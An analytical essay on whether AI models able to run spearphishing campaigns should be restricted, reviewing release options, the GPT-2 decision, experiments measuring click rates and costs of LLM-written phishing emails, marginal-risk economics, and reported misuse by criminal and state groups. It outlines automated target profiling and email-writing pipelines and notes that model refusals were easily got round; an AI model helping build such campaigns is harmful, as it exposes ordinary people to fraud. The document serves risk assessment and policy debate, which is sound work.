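# Whether AI models that can run spearphishing campaigns should be restricted, and who decides on their release

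## Spearphishing, model release and the argument for restriction

Spearphishing is fraud or intrusion through a message written for one particular person. The attacker finds out whom the target works with and what they are busy with, then uses those facts to pass for someone the target would trust. Both criminals and governments use it. In 2014, hackers linked to the North Korean government got into Sony by spearphishing its executives, causing an estimated $70 million to $100 million in damage. Two years later, Russian hackers used a phishing message to get into the private email of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign chair. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, cites both cases as background to a newer worry that language models, the AI systems that produce text, can take over much of the research and writing such attacks require. A company that has trained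 a model with this ability must decide whether to limit who can use it, and other people may think the company should not decide alone.

### Four terms

Social engineering, the broadest of the terms, means deceiving people into acting against their own or their organisation's interest, whereas a technical attack exploits a flaw in software. It does not have to involve a computer. For example, a stranger in a courier's jacket who talks a receptionist into opening a locked door is doing social engineering.

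*Phishing*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, describes phishing as social engineering delivered electronically. An example is a false security notice sent to a million addresses in a bank's name. Spearphishing is phishing tailored to its target, such as a message to one accounts clerk that names the supplier she paid last week and the manager who approved the payment.

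Definitions of spearphishing differ slightly. MITRE also counts a message aimed at a whole company or industry, while *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) emphasises collecting and using information about the target. The narrower sense, a message to a particular person built on facts about that person, is the useful one for discussing AI because language models reduce the work of personalising messages.

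A malicious payload is what a message delivers once the target acts on it, such as harmful software in an attachment or a linked page that steals passwords. Attackers sometimes prefer links because, as MITRE notes, some defences inspect attachments. Some attacks have no payload. In what MITRE calls *Phishing for Information*, the attacker wants only an answer. In what the security industry calls business email compromise, a criminal poses as a trusted figure inside an organisation and deceives an employee, for instance into making a payment. A model that refused every request for harmful software could still write the criminal's message.

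### How a campaign runs

Hazell divides a campaign into three stages: collect, contact and compromise. A finer division shows which steps require persuasion and which require technical skill.

| Step | What the attacker does | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picks people who have money or access, or who seem likely to respond | Judgement, and some data work if the list is long |
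| Gathering facts | Reads profiles, posts and company pages | Research, on which the persuasion depends |
| Writing | Composes a message that fits both the supposed sender and the recipient | Persuasion |
| Delivering | Sends it from a credible account, past the filters, with any payload | Technical skill |
| Replying | Answers questions and doubts until the target acts | Persuasion |
| Exploiting | Goes further into the network, or moves the money out of reach | Technical skill for access; a way to receive funds for fraud |

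For a long time, software helped attackers more with the technical side of spearphishing than with the persuasion. Seymour and Tully wrote in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, a 2016 conference paper, that the standard toolkit for security testers already automated payloads but left users to gather their own data on each target, and that no existing framework tailored the message. The remaining technical steps have since become easier. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month.

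Persuasion by hand is slow, and this has kept spearphishing rare relative to ordinary phishing. Brundage and colleagues describe the attacker's position as a trade-off between scale and effectiveness: generic messages almost always fail but cost next to nothing, while tailored ones work better and nobody could send them en masse. Hazell gives the economics, which fit into one line. An attack on a given person pays when

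p × v > c

where p is the chance that the person falls for it, v is what the attacker then gains, and c is the cost of preparing the attack on that person. When c is several hours of skilled work, only people with a high v are worth the trouble. Wealth and access are very unevenly distributed, roughly along a power law, so there are few such people and a great many just below them. Suppose that the number of people worth more than v falls in proportion to 1/v. Then a tenfold cut in c, with p unchanged, multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by ten.

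Hazell estimated in 2023 that a model could write 1,000 tailored emails for about $10. That covers only the writing, and delivery and exploitation cost extra. Brundage and colleagues also expected that an attacker might no longer need to speak the target's language.

The current scale of the problem depends on whether one counts complaints or losses. Jackson and colleagues cite 193,407 complaints of phishing and spoofing to the FBI in 2024, more than for any other type of crime. Reported losses were a little over $70 million, about as much as the attack on Sony alone cost.

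### What release can mean

Developers can release a model to varying degrees, and four points on that range matter most.

The most restrictive option is for the developer to withhold the model so that only its own staff use it. A less restrictive option is trusted access, where the developer lets in users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A public service with safeguards is less restrictive still, because anyone can send requests, but the model stays on computers that the developer controls. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) lists measures that this control allows: filtering requests and answers, keeping a log, checking customers against lists of known scammers, and cutting off accounts whose requests look suspicious over time.

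The most open form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The developer can include safeguards, but users can remove them, sometimes easily. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code was enough to disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

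The last point, unlike the others, cannot be reversed. A company that finds its public service being used for fraud can tighten the filters or withdraw the model the same day, but it can do neither once others hold copies of the parameters. A developer may also treat abilities differently, offering a general model to everyone and reserving some functions for users it has checked. "Restriction" can therefore mean anything from refusing certain requests to keeping the whole model in-house, so two people who favour it may want quite different things.

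### From a Twitter bot to GPT-2

Researchers tried out much of this range within three years, on systems that were primitive by present standards. John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security firm ZeroFox presented a program called SNAP_R at the Black Hat conference (The Register, August 2016). SNAP_R sorted Twitter users by their profiles and activity and picked those who looked valuable or easy to fool. It then wrote each target a short message with a link, based on a topic from the target's own posts, and posted it when the target was usually active.

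Twitter suited a weak text generator because its users tolerated broken English and expected shortened links. An earlier email program, Honey-Phish, targeted 41 phishers and got responses from only 2. Seymour and Tully tested their Twitter program on 90 users and reported a success rate, measured in clicks, of between 30% and 66%.

According to Computerworld, they published the tool with a deliberate defect to hinder malicious use, and said they could remove the defect for security researchers whose identity they had verified. This was trusted access on a very small scale, with two doctoral students verifying identities.

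*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2018. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies. They cited the Twitter demonstration as a proof of concept and predicted that automation would ease the trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of attacks. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, but said one would be hard to distinguish from an attack carried out by people or simple automation.

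They were tentative about release, proposing research into risk assessment before publication and into "central access licensing", under which people would use a capability through a central provider and on its terms. They also observed that other people often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, which would make any limit on their spread hard to maintain.

A year later, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-2, a general-purpose language model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and listed the automated production of "spam/phishing content" among its possible malicious uses, along with misleading news, impersonation and abusive posts. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version less than a tenth of that size. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure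 the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

Critics objected to how OpenAI withheld the model as much as to the decision itself. The digital-rights group EFF argued that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding was correct, and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the company, arguing that researchers have to consider how their releases could be misused.

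OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released a model of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the first announcement. Meanwhile, four partner research institutions studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

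OpenAI took the final step for reasons that recur in the later debate. Its staff had monitored public forums and found people discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no actual cases. They thought that getting convincing template messages from the model consistently still took a good deal of human oversight. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Outsiders had meanwhile replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its copy, so withholding the original protected less than it had in February. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums detects amateurs but reveals little about states or sophisticated criminal groups.

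### The argument in four premises

OpenAI was weighing what its model could do, what release would add and what legitimate users would lose. The case for restricting models that can spearphish puts those considerations in order:

1. AI models can run spearphishing campaigns, or enough of the steps to replace the skilled labour that has limited them.
2. Releasing such a model adds harm beyond what attackers can already do with the tools they have.
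3. Some restriction on release can separate harmful from legitimate use.
4. The benefit of that restriction exceeds its cost.

If all four hold, developers should not release such models without the restriction.

People often confuse the first premise, which is about the model's ability, with the second, which is about whether releasing it would make a difference. A model might write excellent fraudulent messages and still add nothing to what attackers can do, if they already have another model that writes them equally well. The risk that a release adds is called marginal risk. It depends on conditions at the time of release, so the second premise can be true of a model one year and false of the same model the next, as OpenAI came to think about GPT-2.

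Dual use is a problem for the third premise. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a phishing message can read like a marketing email. Security firms also send mock attacks to test their clients' staff. The developer might still separate harmful from legitimate use by looking at who the user is, or at what an account does over many requests, instead of judging single messages.

For the fourth premise Anderljung and Hazell offer a way of reckoning, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Let H be the total harm from misuse of a model and B the total value of its legitimate use. A restriction removes some share h of the harm and some share b of the value. It does more good than damage when hH is greater than bB, or

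(H / B) × (h / b) > 1.

The first factor is their Value Ratio, and the second is their Targetedness Ratio. Their text inverts the second ratio at one point, but their equation requires the form used here. To take invented figures, if legitimate use is worth a hundred times the harm, a restriction that prevents half of the harm breaks even when it destroys 0.5% of the legitimate value. It is clearly worthwhile if it destroys only 0.1%, but at 5% it does ten times as much damage as good.

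H should include only marginal harm, because a restriction does not prevent harm that attackers would have done anyway with other tools. The sum also omits downsides of restriction other than the lost value of use, such as the money spent on running the checks and the loss of privacy when a company logs what its customers write.

Anderljung and Hazell add a condition to the formula. They think restricting a capability is warranted when downstream measures, such as screening incoming mail or punishing offenders, are not enough. They suspect that better message screening may be the most effective measure against spearphishing, but they also see a case for keeping advanced models behind an interface where the developer can flag suspicious requests and investigate the users who make them.

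The argument also has to be made separately for each way a model could be released. A model might add little harm as a monitored public service but a good deal with open weights, in which case the second premise would hold only for the open-weights release.

The four premises don't specify who should judge them. Someone who accepts all four could want the developer to decide, because it knows the model best, or a public authority, because the developer profits from release while the losses fall on strangers. Jackson and colleagues, who work on measuring such risks, hold that even precise measurement would not settle how much risk is intolerable. They regard that as a question for society, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks seldom control the systems. In 2016 two researchers decided who counted as a legitimate user of their tool, and in 2019 OpenAI decided when the public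 could have GPT-2. OpenAI urged governments at the time to track the progress and spread of such systems, so that laboratories and governments would have better evidence for decisions about publication, but it did not say which of them should make the final decision.

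## How well models run spearphishing campaigns

To run a spearphishing campaign, an AI model needs to write a message that a particular person will believe, carry out the campaign without help, from researching the targets to answering their replies, and deliver a payload that works, so that someone who falls for the message loses a password or lets an intruder in. Experiments since 2023 provide good evidence about writing, partial evidence about running a campaign and very little about payloads. The experiments with real recipients don't measure what happens after someone clicks a link.

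### An early demonstration without recipients

In 2023, Hazell used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament. GPT-4 wrote a program to collect their Wikipedia pages, GPT-3.5 condensed each page into a biography, and the emails drew on each politician's region, party and interests. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no background in cybersecurity and did the work in a few hours.

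Hazell showed that models could write many spearphishing emails at low cost, but never sent them, so the exercise did not test whether any MP would have believed them. Hazell also got GPT-4 to write some basic malicious code, but did not take this as evidence that models could design sophisticated malware.

The demonstration led Hazell to argue for controlled access through an interface that the provider monitors. A small model could screen requests and pass risky ones to a stronger model, and the provider could help the police trace a fraudulent message to an account. Hazell thought training a model to refuse was unpromising because users could often persuade it to comply. Filtering the training data seemed no better, since a model that could not write a phishing email might not write a competent ordinary one either.

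The case for controlled access depends on controlled models being clearly better than open-weight ones. When Hazell tried a leading open-weight model in early 2023, its best emails were about as good as GPT-3.5's, but others were poor or irrelevant. Hazell thought controlled access was worth having while controlled models stayed ahead, and advised policymakers not to rush into regulating open models.

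### Two experiments with real recipients

For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers in 2024. They recruited them with flyers around campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone afterwards.

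They assigned the volunteers at random to four groups:

- The control group received ordinary spam, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. It advertised a paid research workshop.
- Another group received an email by human experts in persuasion.
- For the fully automated group, a program used GPT-4o to research each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email, which it then sent.
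- The last group received emails from the same program, but the researchers could correct its work first.

The click rates were 12% for the control, 54% for both the human experts and full automation, and 56% for automation with human help. The program's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. The volunteers had made profiling easier by stating where they worked or studied.

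Full automation cost about four cents an email. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. They estimated that building a program to automate the work would cost about $16,000, which an attacker would recover after 2,800 to 46,000 targets, depending on how often a click led to money.

With about 25 people in each group, the click rates are imprecise. The 54% for full automation corresponds to 14 clicks among 26 people. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

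[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For 14 out of 26 it runs from about 35% to 71%. The control group's 3 clicks out of 26 give an interval from 4% to 29%. The automated emails clearly did better than the spam, but how much better is uncertain.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger experiment, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig, as part of their compulsory security training. The employees did not give individual consent and could not opt out. The staff council and the data protection officers approved the arrangement, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously. A week before the first emails went out, the university warned staff that an exercise was coming and told them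 to delete anything suspicious.

The program started with only an email address. It searched the web, wrote a profile of the recipient from up to five pages, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote an email. Czybik and colleagues ran open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on their own hardware, reasoning that a cautious attacker would avoid a company's online service. They read every email before sending it and removed four.

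Of the 3,310 people who were sent an automated personalized email, 330 (10.0%) clicked. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, and whether a person or a model wrote them made little difference. A senior researcher also wrote personalized emails to 100 people, and 24 of the 99 who received them (24.2%) clicked. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, while each automated one took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents.

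Personalisation a little less than doubled the click rate in the study by Czybik and colleagues, who overstate the effect when they conclude that it almost tripled the rate. Most of the generic emails went to people about whom the web search had found nothing, and those people were less likely to click on generic emails. Among people with some public information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked, or 5.9%. The comparable rate for automated personal emails that arrived was 10.4%.

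### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

The two experiments differed in almost everything that affects a click rate.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers from university circles | 7,741 employees of one university |
| What they expected | Marketing emails | A phishing exercise |
| What the program started with | Affiliation and field of work | An email address |
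| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small open-weight models |
| Generic email | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personal email by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Email by a human | 54%, one text for the whole group | 24.2%, one text per person |

Recruitment and consent probably explain much of the gap. The volunteers had answered an advertisement for a study and were expecting emails from strangers, so an invitation to collaborate on research would not have seemed odd, while the employees had just read a warning about phishing. Even generic spam did three times as well with the volunteers as with the employees.

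Comparing each result with its own baseline narrows the gap. Among the volunteers, personalized emails written by a model did about 4.5 times as well as generic ones. Among the employees, they did 2.6 times as well, or a little under twice as well in the fairer comparison. The 4.5 figure is fragile because the control group had only three clicks. With five, it would have been 2.8.

The models may account for some of the remaining difference. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, it produced better profiles than their local models.

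Both teams counted any click on the link as a success, but neither measured what share of the people who read the email clicked. The 2024 version of the volunteer study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reports that only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have opened the email, so the click rate among those who read it could be higher than 54%.

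The 10% rate is the better starting point for an attack on people who have never heard of the sender, though it is probably too low for staff who haven't been warned recently. The 54% rate is possible when the recipients expect such mail and the models are stronger.

The higher figure also appears in Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which gives a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing emails and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, the comparison is with 12% for conventional phishing, and AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding and colleagues report the same click rates and profitability estimate in a paper first released in 2024, so Microsoft very probably took the figures from them. If so, this often-cited statistic comes from 14 clicks by volunteers, not from attacks that Microsoft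 observed.

### Models compared with human writers

Heiding and colleagues say that their automated emails performed on par with those of human experts. However, the experts wrote a single email about interdisciplinary research posts, which went to everyone in their group, while the program wrote a separate email for each person. Individually tailored AI emails therefore did about as well as one well-aimed group email, which is a weaker finding than parity at spearphishing.

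A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). With such small numbers, this gap may be due to chance. Even if the mistake is ignored, the 95% interval for the difference between the experts and the program extends about 28 percentage points in either direction.

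The German experiment is a better test of individual tailoring, because the human writer and the models worked from the same kind of public information and used the same invented senders. The human did 2.4 times as well as the models. The human's result was 24.2%, with an interval from about 17% to 34%, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. Czybik and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. That seems wrong to me, because what one researcher achieved in seven minutes per target doesn't limit what a better model could do.

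Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) tracks over two years how AI phishing attacks compared with those of the company's "red team", the staff who devise attacks for testing. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, including the AI agent it tested, and sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees.

| Round | Clicked on the AI's attacks | Clicked on the red team's attacks |
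|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt reports that AI improved by 55% relative to humans between 2023 and 2025, a figure it gets by adding AI's 31% deficit in 2023 to its 24% lead in 2025. But the AI's click rate fell slightly over that period, while the human red team's almost halved. Hoxhunt also cautions against comparing the two years directly, because it tested single prompts to ChatGPT in 2023 and a purpose-built agent later. The change between the last two rounds is more informative. The AI's click rate rose by about a third in a few months, while the red team's barely changed. However, one of the agent's two tasks was to improve attacks that people had written, so its results do not all reflect unaided work.

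*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites another study, of about 9,000 people at a large university, which found that AI emails posing as internal mail worked as well as those by communications professionals. So models from 2024 could compete with professionals on a single email. A person who puts effort into each target may still write a better one, but models have a clearer advantage in volume because they can write thousands.

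### When personal details help

More information about a target did not always produce a better email. Czybik and colleagues grouped recipients by the length of the profile that the program had written about them. The click rate for personalised emails was 12.7% among people with short profiles, 12.1% with medium ones and 6.3% with long ones. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails 5.5% of the time, so personalisation made almost no difference for them.

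The researchers' explanation is that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them and drifting away from concrete facts. Some of their evidence is thin, since the typical email repeated 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in shorter ones. People with a large public presence may also be warier of unsolicited invitations, which the experiment cannot rule out.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which details matter. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who gave their employer, job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o used this to write eight emails for each person, at four levels of detail. The participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report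 it.

When the email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When it also mentioned a colleague and a project, this rose to 43.0%, and the average convincingness rating rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100. Among those who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%. Security teams rely on these reports to warn other staff.

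These are stated intentions, so they can't be compared directly with click rates from real inboxes. The participants' explanations are more useful. In 329 comments about personal details, participants said 220 times that the details made an email more convincing and 109 times that they made it less convincing. One participant became suspicious when an email mentioned lesson plans, because their job didn't involve any. Others would have expected a phone call or an office chat message instead of an email. Accurate details help, but a model can reveal the deception by guessing wrongly about someone's work.

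Francia and colleagues used a disclosed survey to avoid sending personalised deceptive messages to real workplaces. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) raises the same ethical concern and also measures how suspicious people find AI emails, but does not record whether the intended targets would click. Designs that protect participants in this way therefore provide less evidence about behaviour.

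### From a click to a compromise

Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees and gets the same click rates as the German experiment. The last column of the table also assumes that each click independently has a 1% chance of leading to a compromise, which is an invented figure.

| Type of email | Clicks | Effort | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | One message | 32% |
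| Personalised by a model | 100 | About $30 and 12.5 hours of computing | 63% |
| Personalised by a person | 242 | About 117 hours of skilled work | 91% |

The benefit of personalisation depends heavily on the assumed share of clicks that lead to a compromise. If one click in ten did, the generic email would already give the attacker a 98% chance of at least one compromise. More clicks would then add little for an intruder who needs only one way into the network, though they would still matter to a fraudster who profits from each victim.

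Nobody in these experiments measured how often people who click a phishing link become victims. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of this rate, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. At those rates, 100 clicks would produce about one to eight victims. The researchers' estimates of an attacker's profit depend on these borrowed figures.

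*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* notes that a click is often not enough for an attack to succeed, because security systems check links and prevent automatic downloads. It adds that much of the earlier research studied only the messages and neglected the websites behind them, and it examines whether AI coding agents can build such sites. In the two experiments with real recipients, the links led to a survey and to a training page, so the results provide no evidence about whether a model can deliver a working payload.

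Spam filters can also stop an attack before anyone clicks. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their server from its spam filter, so their click rates don't account for emails the filter would have blocked. The exemption may have made little difference, since the university's commercial filter flagged only one email when they tested it on 3,949 of theirs. They point out that a defender who had noticed the recurring sender names could have blocked the campaign more easily.

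Heiding and colleagues had more success using language models as filters. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, including all 51 that the program had written for the volunteers, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of those 51 and wrongly flagged two legitimate emails. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

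Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. That error rate would be unworkable for an office that receives thousands of genuine emails a day. The experiment does suggest that a model asked to look for deception can detect emails that fool people.

### What the models did not have to do

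In these experiments, "fully automated" means that the programs researched people and wrote to them without human effort on each message. Humans still chose the targets, wrote the instructions, set up the sending domains and built the software, which took Heiding and colleagues an estimated 260 hours.

Heiding and colleagues also did not test whether the models could keep a deception going, for example by answering a suspicious question or handling a phone call. Each recipient got one email with a link, and the experiment ended when the recipient clicked or ignored it. Much fraud, particularly business email compromise, depends on the exchange that follows the first email and may need no link at all, so a click rate would not measure it. Hazell expected in 2023 that models would use conversation to win a target's trust before attacking, and noted that scammers were already cloning the voices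 of relatives. Heiding and colleagues left voice, social media and what happens after a click to future work.

The models tested are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the open-weight models in the German experiment are from the same period. A study's publication date can make its evidence look more current than it is. For example, Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o in a paper published in 2026.

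Newer models would probably do better at the tasks in these experiments. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% of those from a 2023 study. The researchers did the rating themselves, but Hoxhunt's last two rounds also showed improvement. Stronger safeguards could make a company's model refuse more often, although in 2024 the models never refused to research a target, and the researchers easily got round refusals to write the emails. Such safeguards would not have affected the model that wrote the German experiment's emails, a 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers had adapted to the task and ran on their own machine.

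## How much a new model adds to what attackers can already do

Testing the second premise, that release adds harm, requires comparing what happens if the developer releases the model with what happens if it doesn't. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a method for such comparisons. It defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extra risk they pose to society relative to closed models, older technology or some other reference point. The definition works just as well for other forms of release.

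### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who poses it, the harm that already occurs, and the existing defences. They then look for evidence of what the new models add, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of the studies incomplete.

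Kapoor and colleagues used Hazell's 2023 study as their spearphishing example. They thought Hazell had clearly identified the threat: low-skilled attackers who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model. But Hazell gave only examples of past attacks, without estimating their overall harm, and did not analyse how well the protections in email services and operating systems work. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence in the study of what the models add. They thought Hazell should have examined whether existing defences would fail and whether such messages were already cheap to produce without AI. They concluded only that the study could not show an increase in risk by itself, not that it was wrong.

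Later experiments fill some of these gaps. Kapoor and colleagues gave spam filters as an example of a defence that works against spearphishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. That now looks optimistic, because the German university's filter caught almost none of the emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. Their experiment also compared AI emails with generic and hand-written ones, a comparison that studies of marginal risk should include.

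Kapoor and colleagues let analysts choose whether the baseline for judging a release is the present situation or a hypothetical one, such as the same model behind a monitored interface. They warn against assuming that the monitored version is safe, because users can get round its safeguards too. Four baselines are worth considering for spearphishing.

| Baseline | Closest available evidence | What a new model seems to add |
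|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.9% of German university staff clicked on generic emails and 10.0% on personalised AI ones | A good deal |
| Last year's models | The click rate on Hoxhunt's AI attacks rose from 2.1% to 2.78% in four months | A little with each release |
| Open-weight models | Small open-weight models produced the 10.0% | Only what it does better than they do |
| Hired criminals | 24.2% clicked when a researcher spent seven minutes on each email | Volume, and perhaps no quality |

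Suppose a new model would get 15% of the German staff to click (an invented figure). It would get nearly four times as many clicks as generic email, one and a half times as many as the open-weight models, and about 40% fewer than the human writer. A developer who wanted to release the model would probably quote the comparison with open-weight models, and a critic would probably quote the comparison with generic email.

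The right baseline also depends on the attacker. An intelligence service employs people who write well in the target's language, so its baseline is its own staff. A lone fraudster with poor English may have only a generic template, or may buy help. By November 2025, Google had found several tools for sale on the criminal market designed to support phishing and other attacks.

Comparing each model only with the last one can make a rising risk look normal. If a company releases any model that adds no more than 10% to the harm its predecessor made possible, ten releases at that limit would raise the harm to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰) without breaking the rule. The same can happen between companies if each justifies its release by pointing to a rival's. Some safety policies use a moving baseline like this. The cyber-offence threshold in Amazon's framework, as Jackson and colleagues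 summarise it, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so the same ability counts for less as public tools improve.

Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as a world without AI, overstates the model's effect because it counts harm that would continue if the developer withheld the model. A moving baseline, which includes the AI models attackers can already use, is better for estimating what a single release decision can change. A fixed baseline is useful for tracking how much worse things have become, which matters for deciding how much to spend on defence or whether to slow the whole series of releases. Reporting both would make gradual growth in risk harder to overlook. A developer would also need to count its own effect on the moving baseline, since publishing a model's weights permanently raises it for every later decision.

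### When an attack pays

Rearranging the condition for a profitable attack, p × v > c, gives the smallest gain worth pursuing when each target costs c and the chance of success is p:

v* = c / p

The figures in this example are invented. An attack has a 1% chance of success whether a person or a model prepares it. Preparing it costs $20 per target with a person and five cents with a model.

| What the target is worth to the attacker | Expected profit by hand | Expected profit with a model |
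|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$19 | $0.95 |
| $500 | −$15 | $4.95 |
| $2,000 | $0 | $19.95 |
| $10,000 | $80 | $99.95 |

The model lowers the smallest gain worth pursuing from $2,000 to $5. An executive from whom an attacker could take $10,000 was already a target, and the model raises the attacker's profit on that person by a quarter. A shopkeeper who would yield $500 was not worth a tailored attack before but now is. Most of the newly exposed people therefore have modest means and less protection than the executive.

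Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from actual cases. Its investigators think autonomous AI reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible payoff much the same, so "previously marginal targets" become viable. They infer this from the economics and do not count such targets.

The two experiments with real recipients measured costs and click rates. Calculating break-even gains from these also requires assumptions about the attacker's labour cost and the share of clicks that lead to a payment. The figures used here, $30 an hour and one click in a hundred, are invented.

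| Experiment and method | Cost per target | Click rate | Smallest gain worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, by hand | $17 (34 minutes) | 54% | about $3,100 |
| Volunteers, automated | $0.04 | 54% | about $7 |
| University staff, by hand | $3.50 (7 minutes) | 24.2% | about $1,400 |
| University staff, automated | $0.03 | 10.0% | $30 |

The first row also assumes that emails written individually by hand would have got the same click rate as the human experts' group email. The German figures are the better guide because a person did write to each recipient individually. They show the threshold falling nearly fiftyfold, compared with more than four hundredfold in the volunteer study. Neither calculation includes the cost of building the software.

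The result depends heavily on wages. If labour costs $1 an hour, the German researcher's method is profitable for any target worth more than about $48, not far above the model's threshold of $30. The human writer also gets more clicks, and so earns more per target than the model when the target is worth over about $60. If labour costs $30 an hour, that figure rises to about $2,400. Cheap AI therefore changes much less for a gang that pays its workers almost nothing than for a criminal who works alone.

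Generic phishing email costs almost nothing to send, so people below these thresholds were already exposed to it. The model's contribution is the difference between personalised and generic email. Among 1,000 German staff, personalisation produced about 61 extra clicks and cost $30. If one click in a hundred leads to a payment, personalisation pays for itself when each payment is more than about $49, or about $67 in the fairer comparison among people with public profiles. Many victims are worth that much to a fraudster, so on these assumptions personalisation would be worthwhile even for someone who already sends bulk email.

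### What attackers have used models for

The companies that run the models have published many cases of misuse, a few of which involve phishing or fraud. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google published an edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September. OpenAI's most recent report, of 8 October, is about Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's latest fraud case, a scam network in the Cambodian town of Poipet, dates from 31 July. TechRadar reported on it in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, as did IT之家, in Chinese, in *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026).

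| Who | What they used models for | Known result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Building target lists, setting up servers, sending phishing emails, watching for successes | Stole mail records from at least eight organisations | Anthropic |
| Iranian developer | Building fake login pages and harmful software aimed at people in Iran | Built and tested the tools; Anthropic did not see live attacks | Anthropic |
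| Chinese app studio | Running fake people on more than 20 dating apps | Reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Anthropic |
| Scam network in Cambodia | Inventing identities, translating messages, making promotional material | Some victims lost thousands of dollars; total unknown | IT之家 |

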